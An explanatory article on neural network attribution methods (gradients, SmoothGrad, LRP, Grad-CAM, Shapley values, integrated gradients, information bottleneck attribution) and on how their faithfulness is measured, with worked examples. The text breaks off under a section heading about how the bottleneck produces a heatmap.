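# Information-Theoretic and Heuristic Attribution Methods in Neural Network Interpretability

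## What is an attribution method, and what makes one principled?

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a neural network. The parts may be pixels, regions of an image or words in a sentence. Developers use the scores to debug models and to find shortcuts, such as a COVID-19 detector relying on something other than the disease. Many methods remain in use because their results looked right or did well in tests. Others follow from an explicit theory of importance, which their proponents expect to make them more trustworthy.

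Given a photograph of a bird, a network that scores each class it knows, and the class "bird", an attribution method returns one number per pixel. These numbers can be drawn as colours to form a heatmap, or attribution map, which would ideally highlight the beak and feathers. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show the maps that nine popular methods produce for the same bird photograph and class. The maps differ considerably, so if only one attribution can be correct, most of the nine are wrong.

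Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for one class on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$. Many methods also need a baseline value to stand in for an absent feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) liken this to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

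### The main methods

The oldest approach in common use for image networks is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. They therefore set

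$$a_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

and, for colour images, took the largest value among the three channels. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. A high score marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the output most.

Gradient maps tend to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and they averaged them over $m$ noisy copies of the input:

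$$a_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise of 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Both figures came from looking at the maps. The researchers had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 random images and judged their own maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad is thus a clear case of a heuristic method, because they adopted it on intuition and test results without deriving it from a definition of importance.

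Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Most image networks of the period used the ReLU activation function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal $R$ through where the unit's input $X$ was positive on the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualisation technique, lets it through where the backward signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a variant that, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, imposes both conditions:

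$$R_{l} = \mathbf{1}[X_l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]\;R_{l+1}.$$

The resulting map is no longer the derivative of the score. Smilkov and colleagues compared four kinds of map and found this kind the sharpest, but prone to failure on images with a uniform background.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

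$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}.$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer. Other rules add a small constant to the denominator for stability or give extra weight to positive contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that mixing rules across layers has worked better in tests than any single rule.

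Grad-CAM gives up pixel detail. It works at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, where the network holds a coarse grid of feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some learned pattern. The gradient of the score, averaged over the $Z$ positions of a feature map, supplies that map's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad a_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

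Stretched to the size of the photograph, the result is a soft blob over the regions that raise the score.

One can also do without derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a patch $p$, occlusion gives

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced by a baseline value}).$$

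This is easy to understand, but it can miss parts of the image that the network uses. Suppose the network can recognise the bird from either its head or its tail. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

Shapley values deal with that case by removing features in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $n$ features. Then

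$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula amounts to revealing the features in random order and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is revealed. Head and tail now get half the credit each, since whichever comes first produces the whole effect. There are $2^n$ subsets of features, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact sum generally infeasible to compute beyond about 20 features, so in practice one estimates it by sampling.

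Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ to show how the gradient alone can miss a variable's effect. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Integrated gradients, which integrates the gradient from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, gives it a score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

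### Two meanings of "principled"

A principled attribution method is one derived from a stated theory. In this literature, that theory has mostly been either a set of axioms or information theory.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms out of frustration with experiments. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up three possible culprits: the artificial images that the test creates, a model that behaves badly, and a bad attribution method. They preferred to state in advance what any acceptable method must satisfy. Their list included the following:

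- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this, as the one-variable example shows.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
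- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

When only one method satisfies a list of axioms, the axioms characterise that method, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains. Integrated gradients is the only method that integrates gradients along a single path and preserves symmetry. A separate theorem shows that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

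The axioms above no longer determine a unique method once averages over several paths are allowed. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because the smaller value determines the minimum. Shapley values split it evenly, because raising either variable alone leaves the output at 0. Both methods then satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

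The axioms also don't specify the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where integrated gradients returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. Neither is a mistake, since each result compares the input with a different baseline. For images, a black baseline makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero for every black pixel, so the attribution map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball.

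Researchers disagree even about which methods satisfy which axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP violates implementation invariance because it multiplies finite differences layer by layer, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as invariant under its standard rules. Each could be right for some networks. When all activations are ReLUs and there are no bias terms, one common form of LRP reduces to the gradient times the input, which is invariant. But the general claim that LRP is invariant looks doubtful, since one pair of equivalent networks with different attributions is enough to refute it.

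The second approach defines a region's importance as the amount of information it provides the network about the answer. The best-known example is Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), a 2020 method that adds noise inside a trained network.

The line between principled and heuristic methods is one of degree, partly because researchers often develop the theory for a method after it is already in use. Deng and colleagues regard most attribution methods as heuristic, and much of their survey concerns justifications that other researchers supplied later. For example, Sarpong and Commey show that the average in SmoothGrad's formula is exactly the gradient of a different model, the original blurred with Gaussian noise. The identity fails if one averages the gradients' absolute values instead, a variant also called SmoothGrad. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024)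 goes further and builds a theoretical framework to explain why adding noise to the input removes noise from the heatmap. Since these justifications left the heatmaps unchanged, it is more useful to ask which of a method's choices the theory dictates and which somebody still had to make by hand than to label the method principled or heuristic.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The information-theoretic methods rest on three quantities. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $Y$ with probabilities $p(y)$ it is

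$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

in bits; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Suppose that half of a collection of photographs show birds. Before looking at a photograph, one's uncertainty about the label "bird" or "not bird" is exactly 1 bit.

Now add a crude beak detector, $Z$, which fires on 80% of the bird photographs and on 20% of the others. When it fires, the probability of a bird is 0.8, and the entropy that remains is $-(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.722$ bits. When it stays silent the probability is 0.2 and the remaining entropy is the same. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

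$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) \approx 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 \text{ bits}.$$

So a detector that is right four times out of five provides only slightly more than a quarter of the information needed to determine the label, while one that fires at random provides none.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

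The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example, the KL divergence of the belief after the detector fires, $(0.8, 0.2)$, from the belief before looking, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.278$ bits. This matches the mutual information because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the beliefs after and before seeing $Z$. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.322 bits.

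### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant part of a signal $X$ as the information it provides about a second variable $Y$. If $X$ is speech, for example, $Y$ could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so one can discard most of the wave without losing any information about the words. The method uses $Y$ in place of the measure of serious errors that the existing theory of lossy compression required, because choosing that measure already decides what is relevant.

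The task is then to find a compressed representation $Z$, computed from $X$ alone and possibly with some randomness, that solves

$$\max_{Z}\; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The first term measures the information $Z$ carries about the target, and the second subtracts $\beta$ for every bit $Z$ retains about the input. Tishby and colleagues wrote the same problem as a minimisation, $I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;Y)$, with $\beta$ on the other term, so a large $\beta$ means little compression in their paper and a lot in the form above.

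The beak detector shows the trade-off. Its output is a fixed function of the photograph and it fires half the time, so it retains 1 bit about the image and scores $0.278 - \beta$. Keeping nothing scores 0. Keeping the whole photograph supplies the full 1 bit about the label if the image determines the label, but the photograph may hold 100,000 bits, for a score of $1 - 100{,}000\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the detector scores highest of the three, and at $\beta = 0.5$ keeping nothing is better. The whole photograph scores highest only when $\beta$ is very small, such as $0.000001$. No representation can score higher on the first term than the image itself, because processing a signal cannot add information about $Y$.

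Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the optimal representation. It maps each input, with high probability, to a code that supports nearly the same predictions about $Y$ as the input does. The KL divergence measures how close the predictions are, and this measure follows from the objective rather than from a separate assumption. An iterative algorithm finds the solution, but it requires the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs and their labels, so attribution methods that build on the bottleneck have to use approximations.

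The choice of mutual information for the objective also seems to have started from an intuition that it captures relevance, according to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020). The connection to a well-defined coding problem came later, just as SmoothGrad's formal justification came after the method itself.

Researchers have used the information bottleneck in two different ways that are easy to confuse. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used it as a theory of how networks learn. In this theory, each layer is a compressed representation of the input, and one can plot how much information it retains about the input against how much it retains about the label. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this plot the information plane and describes a curve on it that separates the achievable trade-offs from the impossible ones. Saxe and colleagues (2018) disputed the theory.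 *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) summarises their objection as being that the 2017 results depended on the experimental set-up and do not hold in general.

The other use of the bottleneck is as an objective for building explanations, and it does not depend on how the dispute over the bottleneck theory of learning is resolved. The person who wants an explanation inserts a bottleneck into a trained network, restricts what passes through it, and observes which parts of the input the prediction still depends on. It does not matter whether the network's layers compressed anything during training. Such a method can still fail for other reasons, for example because it estimates the information poorly.

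### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to matter. If a network recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful map highlights the sky and looks wrong to people, who would find a misleading outline of the bird more plausible. Much of the early praise for heatmaps concerned plausibility. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), for instance, commends SmoothGrad's maps as better aligned with human expectations, yet Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed SmoothGrad, had acknowledged that the scattered pixels in noisy gradient maps might really be central to the network's decision. The same problem affects tests that look more objective, such as measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues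 object that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction, and give the example of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlighted the leaf. That map would score lower on the box test whether or not the network had used the leaf.

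## What does it mean for an attribution to be faithful, and how is it measured?

The most widely used definition of faithfulness comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper also notes that this definition is difficult to use because nobody has settled what a network's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. Researchers have therefore tended to test whatever property they believe a good explanation should have.

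Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests back to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful, which is also the idea behind the axiom of implementation invariance.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A faithful attribution should then barely change when a small change to the input leaves the output alone.
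- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. Heatmaps rely on this assumption because they give each part a single number.

Real networks are unlikely to satisfy any of these fully, so a critic can nearly always find a counterexample to a given method. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model and must lose some information, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather researchers report how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs than whether it passes or fails.

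### Necessary and sufficient features

The assumption of independent contributions fails even for a model that computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$, which outputs 1 if at least one input is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose both inputs are on, and removing an input sets it to its baseline value, "off". Removing only one input leaves the output at 1, so neither input is necessary. Either input alone produces an output of 1, so each is sufficient. Removing both changes the output to 0.

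The inputs score $(0, 0)$ if importance means necessity, as in occlusion, and each gets full credit if it means sufficiency. Shapley values give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, as they did for the bird's head and tail. They give the same scores for the function $x_1$ AND $x_2$, where each input is necessary and neither is sufficient, so one number per feature can't express both properties.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt et al., 2020), which introduced IBA, notes that an image with several instances of an object gives the network redundant evidence about the class. IBA may discard some of that evidence. Whether this is an error depends on whether the user wants one sufficient set of features or everything the network could have used.

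### Tests that remove features

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers remove features in the order that an attribution suggests and record the output. The OR example needs a third input to show how these tests work, so let $x_3$ also be on, with no effect on the output. Compare two attributions:

- the shared map, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which credits both of the inputs that the model uses;
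- the one-sided map, $(1, 0, 0)$, which credits only $x_1$.

Write $x_T$ for the input with only the features in the set $T$ kept, and $x_{\setminus T}$ for the input with those features replaced by the baseline value. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores. The deletion and insertion curves are then

$$D(k) = f(x_{\setminus T_k}), \qquad I(k) = f(x_{T_k}).$$

The deletion curve starts from the full input and should fall quickly if the attribution is faithful. The insertion curve starts from a baseline, often a blurred copy of the image, and should rise quickly. Researchers usually report the area under each curve. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion.

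With the shared map, we delete $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, and the output goes 1, 1, 0, 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.5. The one-sided map leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ tied. If $x_3$ is deleted before $x_2$, the output goes 1, 1, 1, 0 and the area rises to 0.83, so the map gets a worse deletion score for missing $x_2$. Both maps get the same insertion score, because $x_1$ alone is enough to restore the output, which goes 0, 1, 1, 1 with an area of 0.83.

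Schulz and colleagues apply a version of these tests to tiles of 8×8 or 14×14 pixels. They rank the tiles by total attribution and replace them one by one with a constant value. Replacing the most relevant tiles first (MoRF) produces a deletion curve. Following Ancona and colleagues, they argue that this curve is not enough by itself, because networks are sensitive to subtle changes in the input. Replacing a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contains no meaningful information, and a method that finds such tiles would get a good MoRF score.

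Schulz and colleagues therefore also remove the least relevant tiles first (LeRF), which favours methods that identify areas sufficient for the classification. With the same baseline value, the LeRF curve is the insertion curve read from right to left, since removing everything except the top $k$ features produces the same input as inserting only those $k$. To make networks comparable, they rescale the probability of the target class:

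$$s(x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) - b}{t_1 - b},$$

where $t_1$ is the network's average top probability on the original images and $b$ is its average output on fully degraded ones. A score of 1 therefore corresponds to the original performance. The final result is the area between the two curves:

$$\text{degradation score} = \int_0^1 \big[\,s_{\text{LeRF}}(r) - s_{\text{MoRF}}(r)\,\big]\,dr,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the image removed. Random attributions scored 0.000 in their experiments, as one would expect, because a random order makes the two curves the same on average. In the OR example the shared map scores 0.33. The one-sided map scores 0 if $x_3$ goes before $x_2$ on the MoRF curve, so a map that correctly names one of the two relevant inputs can do no better than chance.

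Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which DeYoung and colleagues codified for text, apply the same idea to a fixed number of top features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{T_k}).$$

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top features should lower the model's output, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only those features should lower it little. With $k = 1$ and $x_1$ as the top feature, the OR model gives 0 for both, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. For $x_1$ AND $x_2$, both scores are 1, so comprehensiveness is the best possible and sufficiency the worst. At $k = 2$ the shared map reaches a comprehensiveness of 1, so it helps to report several values of $k$. But low comprehensiveness at any one of them may reflect redundancy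 in the model rather than a bad attribution.

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, doesn't follow the attribution's ranking. One picks many random sets $T$ of $n$ features, removes each set, and computes the correlation between the attribution that went missing and the fall in the output:

$$\text{Sensitivity-}n = \operatorname{corr}_{T}\Big(\sum_{i \in T} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T})\Big), \qquad |T| = n.$$

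Here $f$ is the logit, the network's raw score for the class before conversion to a probability. Schulz and colleagues chose values of $n$ between one pixel and 80% of the image, drew 100 random sets for each, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 images.

In the OR example with $n = 1$, no removal changes the output, so the correlation is undefined. With $n = 2$ there are three possible sets:

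| Inputs removed | Fall in output | Removed attribution, shared map | Removed attribution, one-sided map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The shared map gets a perfect correlation even though it predicts a fall of ½ in two cases where there is none. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every score by 100 wouldn't change it either.

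The size of the removed patches also matters. When Schulz and colleagues removed single pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the test could barely separate them. Removing 8×8 tiles raised the scores to about 0.3. Occlusion with 8×8 patches then scored perfectly at small $n$, because it scores each patch by how much the output falls when that patch is removed, which is what the test measures. The test therefore favors methods that repeat its procedure, which is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark.

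### Soundness and completeness

Tests based only on the order of the features ignore how large the scores are. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the attributions $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(1, 1.1, 100)$. Both give the same deletion curve, though the second gives the last feature far more weight relative to the others.

They propose to measure two kinds of error separately: giving credit to features that the model doesn't use, and missing features that it does. Let $A$ be the set of features with a positive score, $P$ the set of features that the model actually uses, and $u_i$ the amount of predictive information in feature $i$. Then

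$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap P} a_i}{\sum_{i \in A} a_i}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap P} u_i}{\sum_{i \in P} u_i}.$$

Completeness here is unrelated to the axiom of the same name, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ contain equal information, the shared map has soundness and completeness of 1. The one-sided map is also fully sound, but its completeness is ½. A map of $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$ scores ½ on both. These definitions handle the OR example better than any of the removal tests.

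Nobody knows $P$ or $u_i$ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the two properties from the model's accuracy. To estimate soundness, they start with an empty image and add features in batches, from the highest score down. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a set threshold, they count it as unused. They stop once accuracy reaches a chosen level, and soundness is the share of the included attribution that belongs to used batches. To compare two methods' completeness, they remove every feature that each method scores above a threshold. The method whose removals lower accuracy more is the more complete one.

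The procedure assumes that a set of features with which the model performs worse also contains less predictive information. That seems reasonable, but the proof of the soundness formula also requires that a subset of the features that performs as well as the whole set contain the same information. The OR model violates this requirement, because $x_1$ alone performs as well as $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. When applied to both inputs, the formula treats one of them as unused and gives the shared map a soundness of ½ instead of the true value of 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is an approximation and that some features contribute more in combination with others. Adding features in batches and stopping before accuracy levels off should reduce the problem, though probably not for highly redundant images.

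### Agreement and validity

A more recent proposal defines faithfulness by what happens when someone intervenes on the model. It comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs on its own language model, Steerling-8B. They define an attribution as faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions (such as masking a word) and a tolerance $\xi$, if it meets two conditions:

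- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention, before anyone carries it out, to within the tolerance. If $\Delta f$ is the observed change and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$.
- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

People can disagree about the OR model because an attribution's agreement with the model depends on which interventions are included. Suppose the predicted effect of removing several inputs is the sum of their scores. If the interventions remove only one input at a time, $(0, 0)$ predicts every effect exactly. If they also include removing both, $(0, 0)$ is off by 1 on the joint removal, while $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ predicts the joint removal correctly but is off by ½ on each single removal. The pair $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ is off by ⅓ on all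 three, and no other pair has a smaller maximum error. If both scores are at most $\xi$, their sum is at most $2\xi$, so the error on the joint removal is at least $1 - 2\xi$, which exceeds $\xi$ whenever $\xi$ is below ⅓. So no method can produce an attribution with one score per input that is faithful to all three removals with a tolerance below ⅓.

Infidelity, an older measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, applies a similar idea but averages the squared error over a distribution of interventions instead of setting a limit. For removals in the OR example it is

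$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in T} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

$(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ is again best if all three removals are equally likely, but $(0, 0)$ is best if only single removals occur. Unlike Sensitivity-n, infidelity penalises scores of the wrong size, but whoever runs the test still has to choose the interventions.

Validity concerns whether the network was trained on inputs like those that removal produces. A network that wasn't trained on $(0, 0)$ could return anything there, so removing both inputs would measure how it extrapolates rather than how it uses them. Steerling-8B was trained to reconstruct text with some words masked, so a masked word is a familiar input. Most image classifiers weren't trained on images with blanked patches, so the removal tests above give them out-of-distribution inputs.

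The definition favours the kind of model that Guide Labs builds. Validity depends on the model and the intervention, not on the scores, so even a perfect prediction of how blanking a patch affects an ordinary classifier would not count as faithful. That seems too strict if the user is asking about blanked patches, but it is reasonable if the user wants to know what the patch contributed to the original prediction. Madsen and colleagues also judge that gradient methods fail on agreement, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and people usually want to know the effect of removing a feature altogether.

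### The parameter-randomisation check

All of the tests so far compare an attribution with the model's behaviour on altered inputs. One can also alter the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an attribution which explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Their main check works as follows:

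1. Compute the attribution map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They compared the maps using several measures of similarity, including the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is closer to visual resemblance. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. In a separate check, they randomised the data by shuffling the training labels. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network that had learned the true labels.

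The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model or training data. This is strong evidence against using such maps to debug a network. It also shows that visual inspection is unreliable, because guided backpropagation produces some of the sharpest heatmaps.

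With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so an outline of the image remains whatever the gradients are. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both checks, which is true only for the signed scores.

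Whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the randomisation test can depend on the variant. Schulz and colleagues found that its maps stayed similar even when a large part of the network was randomised, whereas Sarpong and Commey report that a different rule, LRP-ε, passes. The two results are compatible because LRP-ε is the form of LRP that can reduce to the gradient times the input.

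Later work has challenged the check on several grounds. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used images with more than one object, so the map for a model trained to recognise one object should not highlight the others. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. The results probably differ because, in an image with a single object, a correct map looks much like an outline. Failing on ordinary photographs is therefore a good reason to distrust a method on such images, but it does not prove that the method is insensitive to the model on all images.

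The measure of similarity matters too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responds to randomisation. But for integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero after the first step and stayed there, so the remaining steps can't show how much the map depends on the lower layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) objects specifically to starting the randomisation from the top. The check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and found low similarity after randomisation, though similarity was higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

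The most important limitation is that passing proves little. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce a different map for every set of weights, and would pass while explaining nothing. The OR model provides a less artificial case. A small network can compute it as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

When both inputs are on, the two terms rise at the same rate and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. Random weights would usually give a different gradient, so the method passes the randomisation check even though it credits neither input in the trained network. Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

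### Why overlap with bounding boxes measures plausibility

Many papers also report how well an attribution locates the object in the image. Schulz and colleagues use boxes that people drew around objects in ImageNet images. If the box contains $n$ pixels, their score is the fraction of the $n$ highest-scored pixels that fall inside it. They restricted the test to 11,849 images in which the box covers less than a third of the picture, and random attributions scored 0.167. They rejected the share of total attribution inside the box as a measure because a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate the sum. That measure would have ranked the plain gradient first on the ResNet-50 classifier.

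The bounding box marks where a person sees the object, so a low score may only mean that the network used the surroundings, as with the cabbage butterfly and its leaf. A high score is also inconclusive, because a method that always outlined the most prominent object would score well even for a network that used only the background.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of the explanation or human-provided labels. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. An attribution should also be able to explain wrong predictions, and the correct label is of little help there. The same objection applies to comparing an attribution of a text with the words that readers marked as evidence.

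Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlighted words had mattered to the model. The highlights would help users spot likely errors, but they would mislead a judge who relied on them to learn why a model had predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

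An attribution's overlap with an object's bounding box can be evidence of faithfulness if researchers know independently that the network uses only that object. They can arrange this by planting the feature that determines the label, but they can't assume it for ordinary photographs.

### What each test rewards and what it cannot show

| Test | What it rewards | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
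| Deletion, or most relevant first | Ranking first the features whose removal lowers the output soonest | Whether the output fell because evidence was missing or because the altered image confused the network |
| Insertion, or least relevant first | Finding a small set of features that is enough for the prediction | Whether the attribution missed other features that would also have been enough |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features whose joint removal lowers the output | Whether a low score comes from a bad attribution or a redundant input |
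| Sufficiency | Top features that preserve the output by themselves | Whether the model needs those features |
| Sensitivity-n | Scores whose sums rise and fall with the drop in output | Whether the scores have the right size |
| Infidelity | Scores that predict the size of the drop | Accuracy under interventions outside the chosen distribution |
| Soundness and completeness | Giving credit to all the features that the model uses and to no others | Exact values for a real network, since its true features are unknown |
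| Agreement and validity | Correct predictions about interventions that the model's training covered | How well an attribution explains a model that never learned to handle missing features |
| Parameter randomisation | Attributions that change when the weights do | Whether the attribution for the trained network is correct |
| Overlap with bounding boxes | Highlighting the object that people marked | Whether the network used that object |

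## How does the information bottleneck produce a heatmap, and what does zero bits guarantee?

IBA searches for the most noise it can add at one layer of a trained network while preserving the prediction, and scores each region by the information that still gets through. Schulz and colleagues claim that IBA has two advantages over other methods, namely that its scores are measured in bits and that a score of zero guarantees the region is unnecessary for the prediction. Both claims depend on conditions that the heatmap doesn't show.

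### From activations to a heatmap

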